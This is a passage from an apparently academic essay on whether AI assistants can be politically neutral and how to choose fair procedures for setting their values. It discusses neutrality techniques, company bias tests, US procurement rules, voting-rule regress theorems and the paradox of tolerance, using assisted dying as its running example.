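Moral realism, if true, would by itself defeat only the first reason, and no major programme depends on that reason. Value monism threatens Spizzirri's use of Berlin more than realism does. If pleasure were the only thing good in itself, developers could in principle rank every outcome by how much pleasure it contained, whether or not this was an objective fact.

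The appeal to uncertainty fits realism better than it fits some kinds of anti-realism. A developer who was certain of error theory would have no moral truth to be unsure about. She might still be unsure what she and her users would want after more reflection, but that is a different reason for caution.

The appeal to usefulness needs the least philosophy, which also makes it the weakest protection. A company that offers many outlooks because customers want them has no reason to include one with very few customers, and it has a commercial reason to offer a cruel one if enough people would pay for it. To include the first or exclude the second, the company needs a view about which outlooks deserve a place, and realism could change that view. A researcher who became a realist could keep building steerable models but might offer users fewer outlooks.

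## Whether an AI system can be politically neutral

Once a company has decided which outlooks its assistant should include, C requires the assistant to stay neutral between them. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no system can be fully neutral. They still want developers to try, because they agree with Joseph Raz that neutrality can be a matter of degree.

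### What is impossible and what is only hard

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that it is impossible, partly because anyone who recommends neutrality already favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility. This does show that no assistant can be neutral about whether to be neutral. But it doesn't follow that an assistant must favour one side on assisted dying, because people on both sides may value tolerance. Fisher and colleagues themselves allow that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept that it rests on such values.

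They also argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate views between left and right are positions too. For example, many people on both sides of the assisted dying debate would reject a law that permits it only for patients with less than six months to live, so an assistant that recommended such a law would be taking a third side. But this argument shows only that recommending a compromise isn't neutral. The assistant could still describe all three positions without recommending any of them.

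Their third argument is that silence favours the stronger side. If assisted dying is illegal where a user lives, an assistant that won't discuss it probably helps to keep the law as it is. Speaking has effects too, and an answer given to millions of people is very unlikely to help both sides equally. In practice, then, an assistant can't be neutral in its effects. But few defenders of state neutrality have asked for neutral effects, and a company can still be neutral in its aims and justifications.

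The other arguments show only that neutrality is difficult, not that it is impossible. Nobody can foresee all the consequences of an answer or be sure of a developer's intentions, so neutrality is hard to verify. Models also learn from slanted text and from raters with their own opinions, and their output is partly random, which makes neutrality hard to achieve. Fisher and colleagues call the complete removal of bias an unsolved research problem, but it may still be solved.

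### Eight ways to come closer

Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques for approximating neutrality, which apply to a single answer, a whole system or all the systems on the market.

| Level | Technique | Applied to "Is assisted dying wrong?" | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The assistant declines to discuss it | The user learns nothing |
| Answer | Avoidance | It says something related, such as where the practice is legal | The question goes unanswered |
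| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | It sets out all the reasonable views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| Answer | Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as biased | A labelled opinion can still sway people |
| System | Uniform neutrality | It gives every user the same answer | It ignores users' circumstances |
| System | Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own view | It reinforces what users already think |
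| System | System transparency | The company publishes the assistant's known leanings | The leanings remain |
| Market | Neutrality through diversity | Users choose between assistants with different leanings | Some groups can't afford to build one |

Suppose a dying patient asks an AI system about assisted dying. If the system refuses to answer, she may not learn what the law allows. If it avoids the question but gives her some information, such as that assisted dying is illegal in her country, she may take this as an endorsement of the law.

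Reasonable pluralism, which resembles Overton pluralism, tells her the most, but it can also mislead her. If the evidence clearly contradicted one side's claims about how often doctors abuse such laws, giving both sides equal space would make that side's claims look better than they are. With labelled bias, the assistant might say that assisted dying is permissible and add that this answer puts a patient's autonomy above the protection of life. She could then discount the opinion, but Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models influence people's political decisions even when people know about the bias.

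Two of the techniques are incompatible, because an assistant that gives a Catholic and a humanist the same answer can't also mirror both their views. (Mirroring is also close to the habit of agreeing with users, which Vishwarupe and colleagues criticise.) A developer who wants to be "more neutral" must therefore first make a moral decision about whether fairness means treating users alike or answering each according to their own views.

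Fisher and colleagues also tested how models behaved. They sorted questions into types and chose the technique they thought suited each, which they describe as a subjective choice. For political opinions, they chose reasonable pluralism or labelled bias. GPT-4o set out several views in 99.3% of its answers, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without labelling its bias in about 21%. For questions drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, they chose a direct answer. GPT-4o gave one 65% of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views in 69% of cases and avoided the question in another 17%.

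Whether Claude did badly depends on whether human rights are open to dispute. Melville Herskovits, who doubted that one declaration could represent every culture, might have preferred Claude's answers. The percentages are approximate, because GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, and agreement was only 75% when humans checked a small sample.

### Maximum equal approval

Another approach is to let the people who disagree judge whether an answer is neutral. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a rule called "maximum equal approval". Researchers ask people on each side of an issue whether an answer fairly represents their view alongside the others. Among the answers that all sides approve of at the same rate, the neutral one is the one with the highest rate. Stray modelled the rule on Wikipedia's policy of describing opposing views in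 a way that people on each side can accept as accurate.

He rejects the simpler idea that a neutral assistant should never change anyone's mind. Such an assistant would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the truth might persuade someone.

Suppose a survey about assisted dying produced these invented results:

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
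| Defends assisted dying | 80% | 30% |
| Condemns it | 25% | 78% |
| Refuses to discuss it | 35% | 35% |
| Gives both cases, then sides with supporters | 72% | 55% |
| Gives both cases and no verdict | 62% | 62% |

The rule first discards any answer if another does better with one side and no worse with the other. This removes the refusal, which is perfectly equal but less popular with both sides than the last answer. From the rest, the rule selects the answer with the smallest gap, which is again the last one. The fourth answer has slightly more total approval (127 points against 124), so choosing the last one means accepting less approval for more equality.

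#### Who counts as a side

The result depends on how the researchers divide people into sides. Suppose 80% of the opponents object on religious grounds and 20% fear that disabled patients will come under pressure. The winning answer might cover only the religious objection, with 70% of the first group and 30% of the second approving of it. Weighted by group size, these average to the opponents' 62%.

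Suppose a new answer covers both objections, and 58% of supporters, 60% of religious opponents and 57% of other opponents approve of it. If all opponents count as one side, the rule rejects the new answer, because about 59% of them approve and the earlier answer does better with both sides. If the two groups of opponents count as separate sides, the rule selects the new answer, because the largest gap in approval falls from 40 points to 3.

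Somebody therefore has to decide how many sides there are before the survey begins. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, suggest a statistical method for this. If there is room for *k* sides, the method guarantees representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population. But Stray thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups. With five, a group needs at least a fifth of the population to be guaranteed representation, so a small sect could be left out. A group's share also depends on whether the population is a city, a country or the world.

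Once a group counts as a side, however, its approval matters as much as that of a side four times its size. Stray and colleagues think this protects minorities. They recognise the objection that treating unequal groups equally can preserve the advantage of the powerful, but reply that people often disagree about which side has more power.

The rule assumes that an information source should keep the trust of all major groups, and that it should include views according to how many people hold them rather than how good their arguments are. Stray defends the rule morally by arguing that people with differing opinions deserve equal respect, even if their opinions are not equally good. A realist could accept this. Stray and colleagues also make a claim closer to P1, that questions involving contested values have no single objective answer, but the rule doesn't depend on it.

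#### What 7,434 Americans approved of

Stray and colleagues tested the rule on 20 divisive American issues, including abortion and gun control. They took 200 questions from Reddit posts and collected 1,600 answers. Five models answered in their usual way, and GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph from each side. The 7,434 participants stated their own positions and rated one answer on each of four issues. The main results use their agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", converted to a scale from 0 to 1. This statement differs slightly from the question Stray first proposed.

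| Answer | Average score from the conservative side | Average score from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, usual | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, usual | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, usual | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama Maverick, usual | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, usual | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Four of the five models pleased liberals more in their usual answers. Grok pleased both sides almost equally, but on 19 of the 20 issues another answer did better with one side and no worse with the other. The balanced answer won under the rule on 60% of the issues. Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides, so people who disagree about a policy can often agree about how an assistant should discuss it.

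People also approved of the balanced answer almost as much as one that took their own side, with approval less than 10% lower on average. But on abortion, which raises some of the same moral questions as assisted dying, approval among conservatives was 26% lower. Stray and colleagues attribute the largest drops to people who object to including the other side at all. One participant wrote that school vouchers have no place, "period", and that the question doesn't have two sides. Someone with this view understands the balanced answer but rejects the value behind it.

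### Neutrality as a condition of sale

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order restricting which language models US federal agencies may buy. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires models to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. They must not manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

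One of the order's examples is an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. Anyone who cares about historical accuracy can object to that. But the order also treats the use of concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias as part of DEI ideology. Americans disagree about whether these concepts describe something real, so defining neutrality this way takes a side in that dispute. The order names no dogma from elsewhere on the political spectrum.

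The exception for visible judgements rests on a different value, openness, which Fisher and colleagues would call transparency. A vendor can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) or similar documents. An assistant that condemned assisted dying might therefore satisfy the principle if its developer was open about it.

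In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. He restated the neutrality principle without mentioning DEI and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Vendors must supply documents about the model and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, but the guidance sets no passing score. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

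The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, then drafted a contract clause. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), named DEI again, left out the exception for visible judgements, and let the government test models against benchmarks it need not disclose. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, report that the June revision dropped the reference to DEI but would require contractors to "ensure" neutrality, not just make commercial efforts towards it. The government would have to reveal its tests only if it penalised a contractor for bias.

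Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the General Services Administration's (GSA) revised AI clause, including its "unbiased AI principles". Robles (2026) reports in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that GSA issued the clause in the autumn, effective 19 October, with some of the changes industry had requested.

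Secret tests make the meaning of "neutral" depend on whoever writes them. Under the June wording, a later administration could change the benchmarks without changing the clause, and a model that had passed as neutral might then fail as ideological.

### How companies test themselves

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked from five political angles. Suppose a user asks why religious fanatics force dying people to suffer. The assistant loses points if it dismisses the user's view, amplifies the angry language, offers its own political opinion, leaves out a legitimate side, or refuses without a good reason. Another model grades the answers. OpenAI found about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's ordinary answers showed any sign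 of political bias. Strongly worded liberal questions led to more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones did.

In its test, OpenAI assumes that an assistant should have no political opinions of its own and that engaging is usually better than refusing. An assistant can therefore lose points for refusing or for labelling its bias, though Fisher and colleagues count both as ways of approximating neutrality. The test also requires coverage only of "legitimate" viewpoints, so someone has to decide which viewpoints qualify.

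Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares how models handle 1,350 pairs of opposite requests, such as a persuasive essay for legalising assisted dying and one against it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated both sides with similar depth and quality in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%.

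Anthropic says it wants Claude to be even-handed out of respect for users' independence, which is a contested liberal value. The test also rewards arguments with similarly strong evidence on each side. If studies clearly showed that legalisation did, or did not, put pressure on disabled patients, an honest pair of essays would be unequal and might lose marks. Anthropic separately asks Claude to be accurate, which can conflict with this symmetry.

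The graders applied different standards of neutrality. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as a second grader, sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but ignored the request. This is avoidance in Fisher and colleagues' sense, and Llama 4's score in particular depended on whether it counted as neutral. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

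Stray and colleagues complain that company tests consider only the American divide between liberals and conservatives and don't ask people on each side what they think of the answers. They found that opinions on some issues, such as the death penalty, barely follow that divide.

*Clash of Languages* (2026) applies Anthropic's criteria to answers in different languages and reports that a model's neutrality also shifts with the language of the prompt. Stray describes research in which models gave different answers in Armenian and Azerbaijani when asked which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to. Both nations have claimed the territory, and Stray thinks all users should get the same answer. A company that agreed would still have to decide whose approval to measure, since Armenians and Azerbaijanis may not recognise the same views as reasonable.

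## Choosing a fair procedure by a fair procedure

A company could let its users vote on whose approval counts in judging its assistant, but it would first have to decide which users can vote and how to combine their votes. People who disagree about values often also disagree about how to settle disagreements, so choosing any procedure seems to require an earlier one.

This regress is especially awkward for the tolerance argument, because its reasoning about outlooks applies to procedures too. If no view of fairness is correct independently of what people value, no procedure has a better claim than its rivals either. Using one then imposes it on everyone who would have preferred another, which P4 condemns. (Constructivists meet the same difficulty when they have to say which procedure makes principles correct.)

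### Who counts, how to measure and how to combine

Some designers hope to avoid imposing their own values by having an AI system act on the combined ethical views of society. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that society has no single combined view. It has many, and the one a system ends up with depends on three choices:

- Standing: whose values count.
- Measurement: how the designers find out what those values are.
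- Aggregation: how the designers combine them.

For an assistant that discusses assisted dying, standing might belong to its users, to patients and doctors, or to everyone in the countries where it operates. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and that leaving them out can skew the result because the young and the old differ on some moral questions. Future generations have no say unless the designers appoint someone to speak for them.

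People's values are difficult to measure because people don't have one consistent set of them. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that asks her how people ought to drive will save energy. Similarly, someone might tell a survey that an assistant should stay out of moral disputes, then give the highest ratings to answers that take their side.

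When designers combine people's values, they have to decide whether strong feelings count for more than weak ones. If strong feelings count for more, the system may have to weigh opposing views that are both infinitely strong, because some people refuse to trade certain values for anything. If a system learns from whoever talks to it, the most persistent people have the most influence. Baum gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up vulgarities from a vocal minority on Twitter.

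Baum argues that designers can't avoid these questions by leaving them to the process or to a capable enough AI, because a process can consider who should have a say only in the way its designers set up. For example, women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. An AI system told to find out whose values count would likewise have to start by consulting somebody. Baum concludes that designers who consult society at most impose less of their own view. That is still worth something, but how much depends on how far the result varies with the three choices.

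### Changing the choices in training

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five exchanges with a language model on topics related to gender and rated each answer for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. People who read the same exchange gave different ratings in about 85% of cases. Ali and colleagues then trained seven models on these ratings in several ways.

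All three of Baum's choices made a difference. On standing, models trained on liberals' ratings did 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 points better on toxicity than those trained on men's. On measurement, a five-point scale reduced toxicity about 22% more than a simple agree-or-disagree format. On aggregation, keeping all the conflicting ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than replacing them with the majority's verdict. Part of this advantage may come from having more data, since a majority vote turns several ratings of an exchange into one. Even the choice between two training algorithms had a large effect, though few people asked to vote on an AI system's values would think to ask about it.

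A developer can't learn from these results which procedure is fair. To count a less toxic model as an improvement, somebody has to decide what is toxic, and the participants disagreed. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did.

Conitzer and colleagues (2024) are among the researchers who want to handle such disagreements with social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a group decision. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) summarises this approach as combining the preferences of the people with a stake in a system into a ranking that the system then follows. This exposes a choice that developers might otherwise make without noticing. But social choice theory offers many rules for combining preferences, which can all give different answers.

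### Eleven people and three policies

Suppose eleven people have to decide what an assistant should do when a user asks whether assisted dying is wrong. Under policy A the assistant states a view, under policy B it sets out all the views, and under policy C it declines to answer.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | B | C |
| 4 | C | B | A |
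| 2 | B | C | A |

Three familiar voting rules produce three different winners:

- Plurality: everyone votes for their favourite. A wins with 5 votes, against 4 for C and 2 for B.
- Borda count: a policy gets 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place. B wins with 13 points, against 10 each for A and C.
- Runoff: the two policies with the most first places face each other. B drops out, its two supporters move to C, and C beats A by 6 to 5.

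Each result is defensible. A has the most first places, nobody ranks B last, and a majority prefers C to A.

So the group decides to vote on the rules. If people care only about the outcome, they will rank each rule by the policy it picks. The five who like A best will put plurality first, the Borda count second and the runoff third, and the others will follow their own rankings of the policies. The table of rankings is the same as before, with rules in place of policies, so each rule picks itself. A vote on which rule to use for this vote would go the same way, as would every vote after that.

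The deadlock depends on all three rules being on the ballot. With only two options, each rule amounts to a simple majority vote, so the Borda count would beat plurality by 6 to 5 and the runoff by 7 to 4, and the assistant would set out all the views. But the five supporters of A have good reason to object to voting in pairs, and the group has no agreed way to overrule them.

A company that trains its assistant on human feedback may already be using one of these rules without having chosen it. Libert and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell that such training implicitly combines differing preferences by a Borda rule. If the eleven people in the example compared the policies in pairs, they would prefer B to A 6 times and B to C 7 times, giving B a Borda score of 13. A model that learned to score policies by how often people preferred them would score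 B highest. B may well be a good policy, but nobody asked the supporters of A whether they accepted the Borda count.

### Rules that would choose themselves

A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 limits the hope of finding a better rule that would satisfy everyone. Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and proposed two conditions. First, if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking should place that option higher. Second, the group's ranking of any two options should depend only on how individuals rank those two. Arrow proved that the only rules that meet both conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

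Plurality voting breaks the second condition. In the example, it ranks A above B by 5 first places to 2. If C's four supporters moved C to the bottom of their lists, they would still prefer B to A, but B would then have 6 first places and overtake A. A group can reasonably accept this, but its members may disagree about which of Arrow's conditions to give up, and that is another disagreement about procedure.

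In *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, Semih Koray (2000) applied this kind of reasoning to the choice of rules. Koray considered rules that are unanimous, meaning that an option wins if it is everybody's favourite, and neutral, meaning that the options' names make no difference. A rule is "universally self-selective" if it would choose itself from any finite set of neutral rules that includes it, whatever people's preferences are. Koray proved that a unanimous and neutral rule is universally self-selective if and only if it is dictatorial.

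A dictatorship passes because the dictator always gets her favourite policy and has no reason to want another rule. The Borda count chose itself in the example but doesn't always do so. If three people rank the policies A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, the Borda count picks B by 7 points to 6, while plurality picks A. If these five people use the Borda count to choose between the two rules, plurality wins by 3 to 2. Since dictatorship is unfair, a sensible conclusion from Koray's theorem is that a rule's ability to choose itself is poor evidence of its fairness.

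Countries that reconsider their voting rule usually compare it with a single alternative. New Zealand voted to replace first-past-the-post in 1993, and the United Kingdom voted to keep it in 2011. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) proves that comparing only two rules at a time doesn't avoid Koray's result, because dictatorships are still the only unanimous and neutral rules that would survive every such contest. The paper also finds an exception, which applies when people's preferences always leave one option that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote. The rule that picks this option is then the only one that is unanimous and neutral, treats all voters alike and always chooses itself. In the eleven-person example, it picks B.

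But sometimes no option beats all the others. If three people rank three policies A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Self-selective social choice functions*, Koray and Slinko instead add a constitution that keeps inefficient rules off the ballot, but the group then has to agree on the constitution.

#### When the regress ends by itself

Takahiro Suzuki and Masahide Horita showed that a large group may not need to agree on a rule. They considered groups choosing among three options by plurality, the Borda count or anti-plurality, in which people vote against their least favourite option. If plurality and the Borda count select one option and anti-plurality selects another, the group votes on which rule to use, then on which rule to use for that vote, and so on. The regress converges if at some level every rule leads to the same final result,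 because the choice of rule then makes no difference.

As the number of voters grows without limit, the probability of convergence approaches 98.2% if every voter is equally likely to have any ranking, independently of the others. On a slightly different assumption about how rankings are distributed, it is 98.8%. In the remaining cases the three rules pick three different options, and the group is stuck like the eleven people above. (These figures require only that convergence is possible for some way of ranking the rules that a voter considers equally good.)

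The eleven people can end the regress by replacing the runoff with anti-plurality. Nobody ranks B last, so anti-plurality picks B, as the Borda count does. Six people prefer B to A. If all six rank the Borda count first and anti-plurality second, every rule on the list chooses one of those two rules, and the final result is B. Only the list of rules has changed, not anyone's values, so whoever draws up the list can decide whether the regress ends.

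The high percentages also depend on the assumptions that opinions are scattered at random and that people judge rules only by their results. But moral opinions tend to cluster, and some people would rather lose under a rule they respect than win under one they don't. So although the theorem is encouraging, it doesn't predict how a dispute about assisted dying would go.

#### Rules that nobody would vote to replace

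A rule could also be stable without winning every contest, if no rival has enough support to replace it. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson (2004) call a constitution "self-stable" if the society that has it would not vote to change it under the constitution's own rules.

In their model, a voting rule is the number of votes needed to replace the status quo. Members don't yet know how they will vote on a future proposal, but each has a probability of favouring change. If everyone has the same probability and the number of members is odd, majority rule is the only self-stable rule.

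Some groups have no self-stable rule. In one of Barberà and Jackson's examples, three of five members each have a probability of 1/2 of favouring change, and the other two have probabilities of 3/8 and 3/16. The first three want change to require two votes, while the other two want it to require three and four votes respectively. If the threshold is three, the first three members can lower it to two. But two votes are then enough to change the rule, so the other two can raise the threshold back to three.

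A separate rule for amendments solves this problem. Barberà and Jackson prove that in any society, a constitution is self-stable if it uses majority rule for ordinary decisions and requires unanimity to change that rule. They don't say that stable constitutions are better. They also argue that votes on the rule matter only while people are unsure which side of an issue they will be on, but most people who argue about assisted dying already know which side they are on.

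### Where the regress could stop

Nobody could complain about a procedure that everybody had accepted. In 1962, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked of constitutional rules, "How is the rule itself chosen?", but as Barberà and Jackson recount, they then set the question aside and concentrated on unanimous consent. Kelsen's objection to unanimity, that it protects the status quo, applies here too, and for an AI system the status quo is whatever the company released. Seven of the eleven people would rather the assistant set out all the views than decline to answer, but if it currently declines, the other four could block the change forever.

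People may not agree that unanimity is a good sign, either. According to the Talmud, the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, acquitted a defendant in a capital case if every judge voted to convict. Libert and colleagues give unanimity a smaller role, holding that a system should not choose an option if every stakeholder prefers another one that every relevant authority permits. Few people would reject this requirement, but it doesn't apply if even one stakeholder disagrees.

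Existing institutions have a great advantage because people already obey them, including many who dislike particular decisions. A company could follow each country's law on assisted dying and leave the argument to legislatures and courts. This stops the regress in practice, but the law rarely settles how an assistant should discuss such a topic, and no legislature represents users in every country. A well-established institution can also be unfair, as when only men could vote on whether women should have the vote.

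A convention doesn't need a vote or a founder. Hume's example was two men who row a boat in time without promising each other anything, each keeping to the stroke because the other does. This works when people care more about acting together than about how they do it, which is why drivers rarely resent the rule about which side of the road to use. But in the eleven-person example, changing the rule can replace someone's favourite policy with their least favourite, so the losers have little reason to go along. Conventions for AI assistants are also recent and are largely the habits of the companies that build them.

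The remaining option is to say openly that one procedure is fairer and explain why. A company could say that it is adopting B because everyone affected deserves an equal say, and the best way to respect this is to choose a policy that no majority would exchange for another. A disability organisation could reply that people who fear being pressured to die deserve more than an equal say. They would then be arguing about the right question, but the company could no longer claim to have stayed out of moral disputes, because it would have stopped the regress with a first-order moral claim. It would also have answered Kasirzadeh's question about who has the authority to choose an AI system's values.

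An openly moral choice is the best of the four, partly because the others depend on it. Consent, law and convention bind someone who rejects the result only if there is a moral reason to respect them. Baum similarly says that decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation need their own justification, which may not be very different from justifying a particular ethical view directly.

A procedure also needs moral judgement after people have adopted it, because they will try to influence the result. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum argues that people need ethics to tell good manipulation from bad. A campaign that persuades people with sound evidence could change the same number of votes as one that frightens them with invented stories, and a rule that only counts votes would treat the two alike.

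### Whether realists face the same regress

Moral realists have an answer that someone who accepts P1 cannot give. If one procedure really is the fair one, it is fair whether or not anybody chose it by a fair procedure. A realist's chain of justification can therefore end in a moral fact, while an anti-realist's can end only in a value that she or other people hold.

In practice, realism helps much less, because the regress comes from disagreement and realism doesn't remove it. Realists disagree about which procedure is fair, and a realist who claims to know still has to deal with people who think she is wrong.

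A realist might skip the procedure and build the theory she believes is correct directly into the system. Baum points out that she would still face similar choices. If the system is to maximise welfare, she has to say whether the welfare of animals and future generations counts, which is much the same as deciding who has standing. If AI systems can feel pleasure and pain, she has to decide about them too, and since software is easy to copy, their welfare could outweigh everyone else's.

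A realist who isn't sure which theory is correct also needs a way to combine theories. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik distinguish moral aggregation from social aggregation, and observe that work on value alignment often uses social aggregation to manage both moral uncertainty and differences between people. The moral parliament similarly gives theories delegates as if they were parties. Suppose a developer divides eleven delegates between three theories, giving them five, four and two, and the theories rank the three policies as the three groups of people did. Plurality, the Borda count and the runoff will again pick three different policies. The developer may be right that one of these policies is objectively best, but she can't use that fact to choose a voting rule until she knows which policy it is.

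## How much intolerance a pluralist AI should tolerate

Some participants in a fair procedure may want to exclude others from it. Suppose an AI company lets its users vote on how its assistant behaves, and 60% of them vote that a religious minority should have no say in future votes. The company must then either overrule a fair vote or accept a result that makes future votes unfair. Philosophers discuss such cases under the name "the paradox of tolerance", which covers two different problems.

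In an endnote to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper warned that if a society extends unlimited tolerance to the intolerant, they will destroy the tolerant, and tolerance with them. This is a prediction about a practical problem. Whether it comes true depends on how strong the intolerant are, and a large, stable country could tolerate a few fanatics indefinitely.

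The logical problem would arise even with only six fanatics. A principle of tolerating every outlook has to cover outlooks that reject the principle. This causes no contradiction while the fanatics only talk, because one can leave an outlook alone without agreeing with it. But if their outlook requires them to lock up heretics, no policy can secure tolerance for both groups, since stopping the fanatics interferes with their outlook and letting them act allows them to suppress the heretics' outlook.

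The practical problem arises for every tolerant policy, whatever the reasons behind it, and a defender of C can answer it by making an exception for dangerous groups. The logical problem affects the tolerance argument itself, because P2 gives no reason for an exception. If no outlook has a better claim than its rivals, the persecutor's claim is as good as the heretic's. P4 does give a reason, since it implies that imposing an outlook on others is wrong. But anyone who accepts P4 must rank the persecutor's outlook as morally worse in at least this respect, so they can't also accept P2 in its moral sense.

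Some critics argue that tolerance is impossible because every limit on it is itself arbitrary and intolerant, so tolerance ends as soon as anyone sets a limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which describes this argument, replies that the critics use "intolerance" both for denying that others deserve tolerance and for refusing to put up with that denial. Only the first rejects tolerance as a norm. This reply works only if there is a good reason to set the limit in one place rather than another.

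### When the tolerant may use force

Popper thought it "most unwise" to suppress intolerant philosophies as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check. He claimed a right to use force because such movements may refuse to argue, forbid their followers to listen to arguments, and teach them to answer with "fists or pistols". Open Inquiry's *The Limits of Toleration*, which draws on his letters and later writings, points out that a cartoon shared on social media omits the two sentences where he said this. The cartoon presents him as holding that any movement that preaches intolerance must be outside the law. In 1981 Popper added that the duty to tolerate an intolerant minority ends when it begins to act violently, and that until then it should be free to publish its theories as rational proposals.

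The essay concludes that Popper's limit on tolerance was violence or direct incitement to it. This is probably close to his view, but he did not hold it consistently. In the endnote he also proposed making "incitement to intolerance" a crime, and in 1981 he wrote that we need not tolerate even the threat of intolerance. He told a publisher in 1978 that he had proposed the paradox "only incidentally". His main reason for tolerance was that everybody makes mistakes. This is an argument from uncertainty and doesn't depend on P1. His exception fits this reason well, since people who answer arguments with violence make it harder for anyone to correct their mistakes.

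John Rawls asked in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) whether tolerant people may suppress a sect that rejects equal liberty. According to *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon* (2015), he thought the sect would have no legitimate complaint if others suppressed it, but that this doesn't give them a right to do so. (Lying to a habitual liar may likewise be wrong, even though he is in no position to complain.) Rawls thought the tolerant may restrict the sect's freedom only if they sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger.

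Medina argues in *Militant Intolerant People* (2010) that Rawls was too optimistic in expecting a sect to become less intolerant when it couldn't get its way, because life on the fringes of society may make its members more extreme. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls went further and would restrict political speech only in a constitutional crisis, when free institutions can no longer work or protect themselves. Medina replies that militant groups could use their freedom to bring about such a crisis, as they helped to do in Weimar Germany. Rawls blamed Weimar's fall on traditional elites who did not support it. Both explanations may be true, but restricting speech only once a crisis has begun offers little protection if the institutions fail quickly.

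Tolerance could also be an agreement that protects only those who keep it. Popper, following Voltaire, thought toleration has to be mutual. He told an audience in Delhi about a community that died out because it held all life sacred, including that of tigers, and added, "Unfortunately the tigers did not reciprocate." This answers the logical problem because the agreement covers only people who leave others alone, not every outlook.

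But somebody has to decide who has broken the agreement. Ressler recounts that John Locke refused to tolerate atheists because he thought promises could not bind them, so he excluded them for what he expected them to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that people often call a group intolerant because they are intolerant themselves. Judging people only by what they have done is safer, though it may mean acting too late. The encyclopedia also distinguishes a truce between groups of similar strength from mutual respect between people who regard one another as political equals. Respect can survive a change in the balance of power, but it depends on an equality that intolerant people deny.

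### Kelsen and militant democracy

Hans Kelsen, who thought that relativism supports majority rule, opposed defending democracy by undemocratic means. Baume and Ragazzoni (2026), in *The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy*, show that he understood the danger. He lived through the fall of Weimar, the Nazis persecuted him because of his Jewish origins, and he admitted that democracy seems condemned to feed "its worst enemy at its own breast". Even so, he wrote in 1932 that a democracy that asserts itself against the will of the majority has stopped being a democracy, and he kept this view after the war.

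He tolerated opinions but not force. He accepted that spreading an idea may be hard to tell apart from preparing a coup, and thought that a democracy worth defending has to live with this danger.

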